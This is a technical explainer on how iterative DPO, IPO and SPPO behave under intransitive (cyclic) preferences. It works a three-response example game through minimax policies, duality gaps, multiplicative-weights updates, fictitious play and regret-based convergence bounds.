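# Training against the latest policy under intransitive preferences: when self-play preference optimization cycles and when it converges

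## The preference game and what changes when the opponent is the latest policy

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from comparisons. A judge (a person, or another model standing in for people) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. Developers can collect comparisons and train on them once, or they can repeat the process, with each newly trained model writing the responses that the judge compares in the next round. Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization), iterative IPO (identity preference optimization) and SPPO (self-play preference optimization) all repeat the process this way, but they use different formulas to turn comparisons into an update.

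Because the model itself generates both responses in each comparison, the loop is a form of self-play, like a chess program training against its current version. Training this way is mostly harmless if the judge's preferences rank all responses from worst to best, because whatever beats today's model ranks higher. But preferences can also run in a circle, in which case a model can beat its predecessor in every round and still return to where it started. Whether it cycles or converges depends on the update rule.

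### Policies, win rates and an example game

A policy, such as a language model, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For two responses y and y′, let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) interprets this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, so a response has a 50% chance of winning against itself. The win rate of one policy over another is the probability that the judge prefers a response sampled from the first policy to one sampled from the second. We can estimate it by sampling many such pairs and taking the share that the first policy wins. The second policy is called the opponent.

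With a real model, the win rate also averages over prompts. Each prompt has its own game, and most of the theory treats these games separately, which is a simplification because a network shares its parameters across all prompts. One prompt with three possible responses is enough to show nearly everything. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods on the following game. Each entry in the preference matrix is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

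| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Response b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. Preferences with such a cycle are intransitive. A Condorcet winner is a response that the judge prefers to every other response more than half the time, and this game has none.

Policies can form a cycle even when responses do not. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. The first policy picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9, the second among 1, 6 and 8, and the third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Response 9 is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response, so no policy beats one that always answers 9. The difficulty arises when the responses themselves form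 a cycle and no other response beats them all.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

A population's preferences can be circular even if no individual's are. Suppose three equally large groups each rank the responses from best to worst.

| Group | Ranking | b over a? | c over b? | a over c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, b, a | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | b, a, c | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | a, c, b | no | yes | yes |
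| Share saying yes | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A randomly chosen person prefers b to a with probability 2/3, c to b with probability 2/3, and a to c with probability 2/3. This is the old voting paradox of Condorcet, and Munos and colleagues use a version of it, with three raters who score each response, to argue that averaged human preferences can be intransitive even if no individual's are. (Whether individuals also have cyclic preferences is a long-running question in psychology.)

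Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so in a population of people with consistent rankings, the three probabilities cannot sum to more than 2. In the example game they sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6, so no such population could produce it. It requires a judge whose criteria change with the pair being compared. That is conceivable for a person or a model, but the game is best taken as a deliberately strong cycle that makes the motion easy to see. How often cycles occur in real preference data is a separate empirical question.

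### Why scores cannot represent a cycle

The standard way to model comparisons gives each response a single number. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of noisy judgement: the judge perceives each response's true score r(y) plus an independent random error, and picks whichever comes out higher. For one particular error distribution (the Gumbel), this gives the Bradley–Terry model:

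P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The probability exceeds one half exactly when r(y) is greater than r(y′). Reproducing the example game would require r(b) > r(a), r(a) > r(c) and r(c) > r(b), which no three numbers can satisfy together. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to reward models in general, that a score implies a total order.

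One can still fit Bradley–Terry scores to cyclic data. Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's overall win rate against the policy that generated the comparisons, even where they get individual pairs wrong. If the data come from an even mixture of a, b and c, the overall win rates are 46.7%, 50% and 53.3%. The fitted model therefore ranks c first and predicts that c beats a about 57% of the time, when it actually does so 20% of the time. If 60% of the sampled responses are c and the rest split evenly between a and b, then a has the highest win rate (60%) and ranks first. The judge's preferences are the same in both cases, but the scores depend on whose responses the judge saw, so a reward model that developers refit each round on the latest policy's responses can rank the same three answers differently from round to round.

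### The minimax policy

Even if no single response is best, a policy can mix responses so that its win rate is at least 50% against every opponent. Any policy with this property is a minimax policy. Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner, bandit researchers call it a von Neumann winner, and most of the language-model papers call it a Nash policy. The last name comes from the Nash equilibrium of the game in which two players each choose a policy and try to beat the other's.

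Some policy always guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent, because the game treats its two players alike. Whatever one wins, the other loses, and swapping their policies swaps their win rates. No policy can guarantee more than 50%, because the opponent can copy it and win half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the best win rate one player can guarantee, v, equals the lowest win rate to which the other can hold that player. By symmetry, the best win rate the other player can guarantee is also v, so the lowest they can hold the first player to is 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, which makes v one half, and some policy attains it.

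When a Condorcet winner exists, the minimax policy puts all its probability there, as Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, note, so the concept agrees with common sense in the easy case. In the example game it has to mix, and the mixture takes a few lines to compute. Every response must have a win rate of at most 50% against the minimax policy. The policy's win rate against itself is the weighted average of those win rates and equals exactly 50%. So every response that it actually uses must sit at exactly 50%, and in a three-way cycle it has to use all three. Write the probabilities as p(a), p(b), p(c), and count each win rate as a margin above or below one half:

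- for a: −0.4 p(b) + 0.3 p(c) = 0
- for b: 0.4 p(a) − 0.4 p(c) = 0
- for c: −0.3 p(a) + 0.4 p(b) = 0

The middle line gives p(a) = p(c), and the top line gives p(b) = ¾ p(c). The probabilities sum to one, so the minimax policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly 36%, 27% and 36%. In any three-way cycle, each response gets probability in proportion to the margin of the contest between the other two. Response b gets the least because the contest between a and c is the closest.

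Munos and colleagues argue that the minimax policy reflects a divided population better than a policy that maximizes a fitted score. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have conflicting tastes. The score-maximizing policy puts all its probability on one response, and switches to another when one group's share crosses a third. The minimax policy stays close to an even split and shifts smoothly as the shares change. Its guarantee is modest, though, because in the example game it only ties with every opponent, and users who ask the same question can get different answers at random. It is still the natural reference point for asking whether self-play converges, because it is the only policy in the example game that no opponent can beat.

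The duality gap measures how far a policy is from that condition. It is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 50%. The doubling comes from the two-player definition, which takes the most an opponent can win against the policy and subtracts the least the policy can win against an opponent. In a symmetric game, these two win rates are equally far from 50%. The best opponent is easy to find because some single response always does as well as any mixture. A policy that always answers a has a gap of 0.8, since b beats it 90% of the time. The even mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has a gap of about 0.07, and the minimax policy has a gap of zero.

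### Training against a fixed opponent

Start with a case that cannot cycle. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO, fix an opponent μ and look for the policy with the highest win rate against it, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average under the new policy of log(π(y) / ref(y)), which is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. With a penalty weight of 1/η, the objective is

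(win rate of π over μ) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ ref)

Setting the derivative for each response equal to a common constant (the probabilities have to sum to one) gives log(π(y) / ref(y)) = η × P(y ≻ μ) + constant. Hence the regularized best response:

π(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ μ))

The solution against a given opponent assigns each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of η times its win rate against that opponent. Zeng and colleagues show that ordinary reward-based training with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, with the reward in place of the win rate.

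Liu and colleagues start their runs from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If this policy is both the opponent and the reference, the win rate of a against it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.46 for b and 0.64 for c. The best opponent is therefore c, and the duality gap is 2 × (0.64 − 0.5) = 0.28. With η = 1, the formula gives an updated policy of about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), which moves a few percentage points of probability from a and b to c.

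Each response has a fixed win rate against a fixed opponent, so training has a fixed objective, and the formula directly gives the policy that maximizes it. Training again with the same opponent and the same reference policy therefore gives the same result.

### Letting the opponent move

Now replace μ by the latest policy, and use the latest policy as the reference as well. Writing π_t for the policy of round t, the update becomes

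π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t))

This is the multiplicative-weights update, also known as mirror descent. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each player as improving against the opponent's current strategy, which in a symmetric game is the same as the player's own, while a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

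Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the first round again gives (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). In the next round the update formula is the same, but the win rates change because the opponent is now the new policy. The win rates of a, b and c go from 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64 to about 0.41, 0.43 and 0.64. Response c is now more common, which helps a, because a beats c, and hurts b, because c beats b. As c keeps growing, a keeps improving until it becomes the best response to favour. Once a is common, the best response to favour is b.

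Comparing each policy only with the previous one is a misleading way to measure progress. In the example, the new policy beats the old one about 50.9% of the time. The update always shifts probability towards responses that do better than average against the old policy, so the new policy beats its predecessor in every round until all the responses in use are tied. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before would therefore see steady improvement even if the policy were circling the equilibrium or moving away from it. The theory relies on the duality gap because it takes every opponent into account.

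### The three choices in an update rule

The move from a fixed opponent to the latest policy also changed the reference policy. It helps to consider these two choices separately, because papers often group them under one method's name and use the same symbol for different policies. Munos and colleagues write μ for the reference policy, while Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use it for the opponent.

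The opponent determines which win rates enter the exponent. Suppose it stays fixed at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) while the reference moves to the latest policy each round. Each round then multiplies in the same factors, and after twenty rounds with η = 1 the policy answers c about 95% of the time. The policy converges to always answering c, which exploits this particular opponent but loses 80% of the time to a. So a fixed opponent removes the cycling but doesn't provide the 50% guarantee.

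The reference decides what pulls the policy back. Suppose the opponent is the latest policy while the reference stays fixed. A policy at which training comes to rest must then satisfy

π(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π))

with π on both sides. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that such a policy is the equilibrium of a regularized game, in which each player pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference. That is generally a different policy from the minimax policy. With (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference and η = 1, it still answers b about 47% of the time, where the minimax policy has 27%. Having an equilibrium to aim at is also no promise that a given sequence of updates reaches it.

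The step size η determines how strongly the policy reacts in one round. With η = 10 instead of 1, the opening round of the example moves the policy from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to about (0.04, 0.21, 0.75), and response a, which was the weakest a round earlier, now beats the policy 64% of the time. With a still larger η, the opening round moves the policy almost entirely to c, and the next round then favors a. Under multiplicative weights, halving every margin in the preference matrix has exactly the same effect as halving η, so a milder cycle with margins in the same proportions moves the policy as the example's cycle would with a smaller step size.

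All of this assumes exact win rates. In practice, training estimates them from sampled responses, and Nan and colleagues stress that these are mostly responses the policy already tends to write. A response that would beat the latest policy may go uncompared for a very long time if the policy almost never produces it.

### The last policy and the average policy

Convergence can refer to the last iterate or the averaged iterate. The last iterate is the policy from the final round. The averaged iterate is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, which answers by picking a round at random and using that round's policy. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a run in the example game always answers a in the first round, b in the second and c in the third, then repeats. Each of these policies loses to some opponent at least 80% of the time, but after any number of full cycles their average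 is the even mixture, which no opponent beats more than about 53% of the time. Several self-play methods have guarantees only for the average. Developers normally keep the last network, however, and *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play in two-player games, gives this as the reason the last iterate's behaviour is what counts. Using the average would mean keeping the models from all rounds stored and ready to answer, which Liu and colleagues call highly inefficient and, to their knowledge, untried with language models. Averaging the networks' parameters takes less storage and computation, but a guarantee for the mixture of policies does not apply to the resulting network.

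## Iterative DPO: large steps against the latest policy

DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, without first fitting a separate reward model. For a comparison that y beat y′, its loss is

−log σ(s(y) − s(y′)), where s(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, which the previous section wrote as 1/η. The loss is the usual one for fitting Bradley–Terry scores, except that the scores s are functions of the policy. A policy that maximizes a reward r under a KL penalty is proportional to ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), so β times its log-ratio to the reference policy equals the reward up to a constant, and fitting the scores therefore also produces the policy.

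One round of iterative DPO has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the latest policy.
2. Have the judge pick the winner of each pair.
3. Minimize the DPO loss on these pairs, with the latest policy as the reference.
4. Make the result the latest policy, and start again.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes iterative DPO and its variants by how closely the reference follows the latest policy and what share of the responses come from that policy. Iterative DPO sets both to their maximum. Online DPO also samples from the latest policy but keeps the reference fixed.

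### If every round finds the best response

Suppose each round went all the way to the best response against the latest policy. In the example game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the policy would answer c, then a, then b, and repeat this cycle forever.

After the first round, each new policy beats its predecessor at least 80% of the time, but the duality gap, which started at 0.28, never falls below 0.6. How closely iterative DPO matches this behavior depends on what its loss fits when no set of scores can reproduce the judge's preferences.

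### What DPO fits to a cycle

Raise the score of one response y slightly. For each opponent y′, the expected loss changes in proportion to σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − P(y ≻ y′), the predicted probability that y wins minus the true one, weighted by how often the pair comes up. At the minimum these changes cancel, so for every response y that the latest policy π_t can produce,

Σ π_t(y′) × σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = P(y ≻ π_t)

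with the sum running over y′. The left side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for y against the latest policy, and the right side is its true win rate. Chen and colleagues and Calandriello and colleagues both derive this condition. It is the property that Munos and colleagues proved for reward models, carried over to DPO.

In the first round of the example, the fitted score for a is about 1.06 below that for c, and the score for b is about 0.77 below that for c. These scores imply that a beats b 43% of the time and c 26% of the time, but the true rates are 10% and 80%. Both pairs of rates give an overall win rate of 39% for a, so DPO training does not favor the true pair.

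Chen and colleagues prove that, among sampling policies that give every response some probability, the choice of policy has no effect on the DPO solution if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. In that case, every round fits the same scores and multiplies the policy by the same factors, so the policy moves steadily towards the best response. If the preferences contain a cycle, the scores change whenever the policy does, and collecting more comparisons per round does not prevent this.

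### A step of 4/β

What follows is a direct calculation rather than a published result. Near a minimax policy that uses all the responses, every win rate is close to 50%, so the fitted scores are close together. The logistic function is almost straight there, with σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Put this into the condition above, and the predicted win rate of y becomes 1/2 plus a quarter of the amount by which s(y) exceeds the average score. Setting that equal to the true win rate gives

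s(y) ≈ 4 × P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

The new policy is π_t(y) × exp(s(y)/β), rescaled, and so

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp((4/β) × P(y ≻ π_t))

This is multiplicative weights with η = 4/β, so the step size is 40 at β = 0.1. The IPO solution from the previous section has step size 1/β, or 10 at the same penalty weight. The factor of 4 comes from the slope of the logistic curve, because the score has to rise by 0.04 to predict a win rate one percentage point above average.

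In their appendix on DPO, Chen and colleagues compute how one round moves a policy that starts near the even mixture, for a cycle in which all three contests have the same margin. The DPO update has exactly the same form as their IPO update, but with a step four times as large. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty weight β used here, so their 4β is 4/β in this report.) They also show that with a fully refreshed reference, the even mixture does not attract nearby policies at any penalty weight. A heavier penalty only slows their movement away from it, for reasons covered with the growth factors of iterative IPO.

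A step size of 40 is large enough to turn a one-point error in the policy into an error of nearly ten points in one round. If one percentage point of probability moves from c to a in the example game's minimax policy, the win rate of b rises to 50.8%, and those of a and c fall to 49.7%. One round at β = 0.1 then raises the probability of b from 27% to about 37%.

### Far from equilibrium

The straight-line approximation fails when the latest policy nearly always gives one response x. The condition then reduces to σ(s(y) − s(x)) = P(y ≻ x), and a round multiplies the odds of y against x by

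(P(y ≻ x) / P(x ≻ y))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, a response that beats x 90% of the time has its odds multiplied by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

An exactly fitted run from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) at this penalty weight answers *c* 99.9% of the time after one round and *a* 94% of the time after the second. These two rounds resemble iterated best response, but the run then stays on *a* for another round before giving *b* for two rounds, *c* for five and *a* for six. The delays occur because the refreshed reference carries the scores of all earlier rounds. By the end of the second round, the probability of *b* has fallen to about one in 10^14, so even multiplying it by billions in one round is not enough to bring it back. Iterated best response does not carry these scores forward, so it predicts the order of the cycle but not the delays.

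This assumes that the fit still includes comparisons with b, but a real sample of pairs would contain none. With only comparisons of a against c, training would favor a, and soon the pairs would compare a with itself, which provides no information. So with finite samples and exact fits, the policy could get stuck on a response that loses 90% of the time to an alternative it never samples.

A real network's behavior at that point is harder to predict. Calandriello and colleagues note that when the sampling policy never produces some response, DPO has infinitely many solutions, because the loss fixes only the ratios among the sampled responses. The probability of an unsampled response can then rise or fall, depending on how the network generalizes.

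### When the penalty stops working

The β in the loss is supposed to keep the policy near its reference, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that it can fail to do so. Liu and colleagues report the result as showing that DPO converges to a deterministic policy for any value of β when preferences are extreme enough.

If y always beats x, the formula for the odds gives an infinite multiplier at every β. Widening the gap between the scores always lowers the DPO loss further, because σ reaches 1 only at infinity. IPO instead penalizes the squared distance between the log-ratio and a finite target. With only two responses, one of which always wins, the IPO solution multiplies the odds by exp(1/(2β)), which is about 150 at β = 0.1.

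This matters even when true preferences are less extreme. A response that beats another 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of winning ten comparisons in a row. If those ten are all the data on the pair, the response never loses in DPO's training data, and only early stopping keeps its probability from approaching one. Calandriello and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary reward-based training to the fact that fitting a separate reward model is itself a source of regularization, and DPO skips that step.

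### Iterative DPO on the example game

Liu and colleagues ran iterative DPO on the example game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). They gave the algorithm only sampled comparisons, as in real training, but enough per round that noise hardly mattered. The policy cycled between extremes, at times answering a with probability close to one, and did not approach the minimax policy.

They explain the cycling as essentially iterated best response. In each round, DPO converges to a nearly deterministic policy, the new comparisons then favor whatever beats it, and the policy moves around the cycle. They connect this to the finding of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

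The explanation fits the picture but not quite the stated settings. The experiment used η = 0.3, which in the printed loss gives a penalty weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The step size near equilibrium is then about 1.2. An exactly fitted opening round would raise c from 30% to about 36%, which is far from a deterministic policy. The preferences, at 80% and 90%, are also not extreme enough to override a penalty of that size. Exact DPO could still reach the extremes at these settings, but by drifting outwards over many rounds. Either that is what happened, or the code uses the parameter differently from the formula. In both cases, iterative DPO's failure to settle on this game is consistent with the theory, but it is weaker evidence that each round jumps to a corner.

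### Where DPO can come to rest

When the reference is refreshed each round, the policy stays the same only if the round leaves all the scores equal. Equal scores predict that every response wins 50% of the time against the policy, and the fit matches predicted win rates to true ones, so every response must tie with the policy. For a policy that uses all the responses, this is the minimax condition. The policy (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) is therefore a fixed point of iterative DPO at every β, and the only one in the example game that uses all three responses. Always giving response a is also a fixed point, but only trivially, because it generates no informative comparisons.

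So iterative DPO has the right resting point and doesn't stay near it. Keeping the reference fixed creates a different problem.

The natural target for a fixed reference is the equilibrium of the regularized game, which online IPO shares. Calandriello and colleagues asked whether online DPO shares it too. At that equilibrium, β times the log-ratio of a response to its reference probability equals its win rate, up to a constant. These are the scores that DPO would have to fit. The equilibrium π* is therefore a stationary point of online DPO only if

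Σ π*(y′) × σ(P(y ≻ π*) − P(y′ ≻ π*)) = P(y ≻ π*)

for every y. They prove that no game with two responses satisfies this unless the judge is indifferent between them.

DPO can miss the regularized equilibrium even with only two responses, where preferences cannot cycle. Suppose one response beats the other 90% of the time, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. At the equilibrium, the scores differ by 0.4, the difference between the responses' win rates against the policy, so the better response gets about 60% of the probability. A score difference of 0.4 predicts that the better response wins only about 60% of the time. DPO fits the scores to the actual 90% win rate, which requires a larger difference and gives the better response 90% of the probability.

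Calandriello and colleagues call the condition difficult to satisfy. Online DPO shares the regularized equilibrium only when the reference policy is already minimax. For positive x, σ(x) is at most 1/2 + x/4, so the response with the highest win rate against π* has a predicted margin over 50% that is at most a quarter of its true margin. The two can agree only if the true margin is zero, which means every response must tie with the equilibrium. Since equal win rates leave the reference unchanged, the equilibrium must be the reference itself. The exception that the paper lists, a symmetric rock-paper-scissors game with an even reference, meets this requirement.

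In the example game, with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the fixed reference and β = 1, online DPO has a stationary point that answers b about 35% of the time, compared with 47% for the regularized equilibrium and 27% for the minimax policy. The DPO point is closer to the minimax policy because DPO reacts about four times as strongly to the same win rates, which has much the same effect as weakening the penalty.

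Even a shared equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. If the favored response wins each contest in the symmetric game 90% of the time, and training fully solves the DPO problem before sampling again, Chen and colleagues' criterion implies that the even mixture is unstable whenever β is below about 0.92, whether or not the reference is fixed. They prove convergence from any starting policy when β is large enough and part of the data comes from a fixed policy, but their condition is very conservative. When half the responses come from an even mixture, it requires β above 72, although the instability they identify in this game disappears at about 0.46. The theorem does not guarantee convergence when all the data come from the latest policy.

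### One fit, or many

Developers could also fit DPO only once, but Swamy and colleagues prove that this can fail to find the minimax policy. In their example, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, and the minimax policy gives two of them equal probability and the third less. A reward model can give the highest reward to one, two, or all three responses. Maximizing the reward then splits probability evenly among the responses with the highest reward, so it never yields the minimax policy.

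This sketch leaves out the KL penalty, which would allow other mixtures. The example game has a minimax policy of the same shape, and there the conclusion still holds with the penalty. Against an even mixture, c has the highest win rate and a the lowest, so DPO gives c the most probability and a the least at every β, whereas the minimax policy gives them equal probability. At β = 0.1, the single fit is roughly 5% a, 20% b and 75% c, and a beats it 65% of the time.

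Swamy and colleagues add that DPO or reward-based training might find the minimax policy on average if developers collect each batch from the latest policy and refit often enough. The calculation above makes this plausible, because near equilibrium a DPO round is a multiplicative-weights round, and with small steps the average policy over many such rounds is guaranteed to be approximately minimax.

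With large steps, the average policy can tend to a slightly different point. As β goes to zero, exactly fitted iterative DPO becomes a form of fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to all past rounds, but with log-odds in place of win rates. In the example game, its average tends to about (0.38, 0.24, 0.38) rather than (0.36, 0.27, 0.36). The error is small here, since the best opponent beats that mixture only about 52% of the time. This result also assumes that every fit is exact, even for responses the policy rarely produces.

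Swamy and colleagues tested this question and got a less encouraging result. They combined three populations, each with consistent preferences over three options, so that the majority preference was cyclic. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a reward model that they kept refitting as the policy changed. The policy typically converged to a single option, far from the minimax policy. If a run stays at one option, the average of its policies eventually approaches that option too. The experiment tests iterative DPO only indirectly, because the reward model learned from a buffer that also held older responses, and a separate algorithm trained the policy. But it shows that frequent refitting is not enough by itself to reach the minimax policy.

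## SPO, SPPO and fictitious play: guarantees for the average of past policies

In iterated best response, each policy answers only the one before it, and an older policy that has gone unanswered soon comes back. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has each new policy answer all its predecessors at once. Write π̄_t for the equal mixture of the first t policies. Then

π_{t+1} = the best response to π̄_t

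In the same year, Julia Robinson proved that if two players with opposed interests both learn this way, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. The two players in a preference game are interchangeable, so one sequence of policies is enough, and its average approaches the minimax policy. In the example game, the individual policies do not converge, because each is a best response that puts all its probability on one response.

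The table follows a run from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

| Policies so far | Latest policy | Best opponent against the latest | Best opponent against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always c | 80% | 57.4% |
| 100 | always a | 90% | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | always b | 90% | 50.8% |

A policy's excess is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against it exceeds 50%, which is half the duality gap. The excess of the average of past policies shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds, so ten times as many rounds reduce it by a factor of about three.

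The rate is slow because the policy repeats each response for longer and longer runs. Each response has a running total of its margins over all past policies, and the response with the highest total becomes the next policy. While the policy repeats that response, its total doesn't change, because a response ties with itself, and another response's total rises until it is slightly higher. The leading total therefore grows by a bounded amount at each changeover, and the time until the next changeover grows in proportion to the leading total. After n changeovers, the leading total is of order n and the number of rounds is of order n², so the excess is of order 1/n, or 1/√T. At round 1,000, the policy is partway through a run of 52 consecutive b responses.

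That calculation covers one small game, and the general bound from Robinson's proof is far weaker. With K responses, the bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2K−2)) over T rounds, so even with three responses, reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Fictitious play also needs fresh samples from all the old policies during training, which Munos and colleagues describe as resource-intensive for language models.

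### Multiplicative weights as softened fictitious play

Multiplicative weights compares responses only with the latest policy, yet it answers the average too. After t rounds the factors from all the updates have piled up:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) × exp(η × [P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_t)])

The sum in brackets is t times the win rate of y against the equal mixture of those policies, so

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) × exp(ηt × P(y ≻ π̄_t))

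This is the regularized best response from the fixed-opponent case, with the average policy as the opponent, the starting policy as the reference and ηt as the step size. Fictitious play would take the exact best response to the same opponent. Multiplicative weights softens that response, but less as t grows. Training this way doesn't require storing the old policies, because the refreshed reference includes their effect.

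### Regret, and why the average is safe

Regret measures how much a learner lost by not sticking to the best single response. After T rounds, take the total of the win rates that this response would have had against the opponents the learner met, and subtract the total that the learner's own policies had. In self-play the opponent in round t is π_t, and a policy wins exactly 50% of the time against itself. The second total is therefore T/2, whatever the policies do:

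Regret(T) = max over y of [P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_T)] − T/2

The bracket equals T × P(y ≻ π̄_T), because playing the mixture means picking one of the T policies at random. Dividing by T gives

max over y of P(y ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2 = Regret(T)/T

No mixed opponent does better against the average policy than the best single response, so the left side is the average policy's excess. The largest margin by which any opponent beats the average is therefore regret divided by T. If a learning rule's regret grows more slowly than T, its average policy approaches the minimax condition.

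The proof allows the policies to cycle for the whole run, provided that no single response would have done much better over that run. Iterated best response does not meet this condition. In each cycle of c, a and b, always answering c would have earned 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.6 expected wins, compared with 1.5 for the policies themselves. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, by 0.1 every three rounds, and the average does not converge to the minimax policy.

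The use of multiplicative weights to solve games in this way goes back to a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, which treats a learner facing an arbitrary sequence of opponents. Earlier algorithms for preference games ran two learners against each other, but Swamy and colleagues proved that one is enough. In their argument, both learners start from the same policy and use the same low-regret algorithm, sharing any random numbers it needs. Because one player's win is the other's loss, the two face the same problem in the first round and make the same update, and by induction they do so in every later round. The second learner is therefore unnecessary. For a language model, this halves the number of networks to train and avoids adversarial training, which is often unstable.

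Their theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy by 2 × Regret(T)/T, which matches the identity above. It holds for any low-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights.

### How many rounds it takes

The regret of multiplicative weights has a short bound. Let Z_t be the number that rescales the probabilities in round t, the average of exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t. Following one response y through all T rounds gives

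π_{T+1}(y) = π_1(y) × exp(η × [P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_T)]) / (Z_1 × … × Z_T)

The left side is a probability, so it is at most one. Taking logarithms,

η × [P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_T)] ≤ ln(1/π_1(y)) + ln Z_1 + … + ln Z_T

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and under π_t they average exactly 1/2. For any such quantity, Hoeffding's lemma gives ln Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Suppose the run starts from an even mixture of K responses, so that ln(1/π_1(y)) = ln K. Dividing by ηT and subtracting 1/2 leaves

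excess of the average ≤ ln K/(ηT) + η/8

The first term is the cost of starting in the wrong place, and small steps make it worse. Large steps increase the second term, which does not shrink with more rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K/T), which gives

excess of the average ≤ √(ln K/(2T))

For three responses and three rounds, the bound is 0.43, so an opponent could still beat the average policy up to 93% of the time. This is uninformative in the example game, where no opponent beats any policy more than 90% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 5,500 rounds with a step size of 0.04. Iterative DPO at β = 0.1 has a step size of about 40 near equilibrium, which is a thousand times larger, and the η/8 term alone then makes the bound useless.

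The guarantee is meant for long runs, and the actual excess can be far smaller than it allows. In the example game, after three rounds from the even mixture with η = 1.71 (the best choice for T = 3), the best opponent beats the average policy only 53.7% of the time. But the even mixture was already close to minimax, and training made it very slightly worse.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate when one response beats every other by a clear margin and no preference among the others exceeds that margin. The excess of the average then shrinks like 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor, because the policy soon gives the winning response almost every time and adds almost no more regret. For example, suppose one of three responses beats both others 80% of the time, and those two tie. With η = 1 and an even start, the total regret over an endless run is about 1.2, so the excess of the average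 is at most one percentage point after 120 rounds.

Averaging makes the policy worse in this case. By round 20, the latest policy gives the winning response more than 99% of the time, while the average still includes all the early rounds and loses to the best opponent by about six points. A developer who knew that the judge's preferences had a clear winner would keep the last policy. The regret bound is also proportional to the number of responses, which would make it too loose to be useful for text. In the example, though, the total regret stays close to ln K however many losing responses there are.

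### SPPO's loss and its theorem

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SPPO, a method that turns multiplicative weights into a training loss for language models. Swamy and colleagues independently developed SPO, which also stands for "self-play preference optimization".

Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update gives a target for each response:

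log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η × P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

DPO and IPO compare two responses, and log Z_t cancels when one subtracts their log-ratios. SPPO fits each response separately and replaces log Z_t by η/2. It minimizes the average, over responses from the latest policy, of

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η × (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²

A response gains probability if it is better than the latest policy, loses probability if it is worse, and keeps the same probability if it ties. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage when there are few comparisons per prompt. A pairwise loss only widens the gap between winner and loser, which it can do by lowering the loser's probability without changing the winner's.

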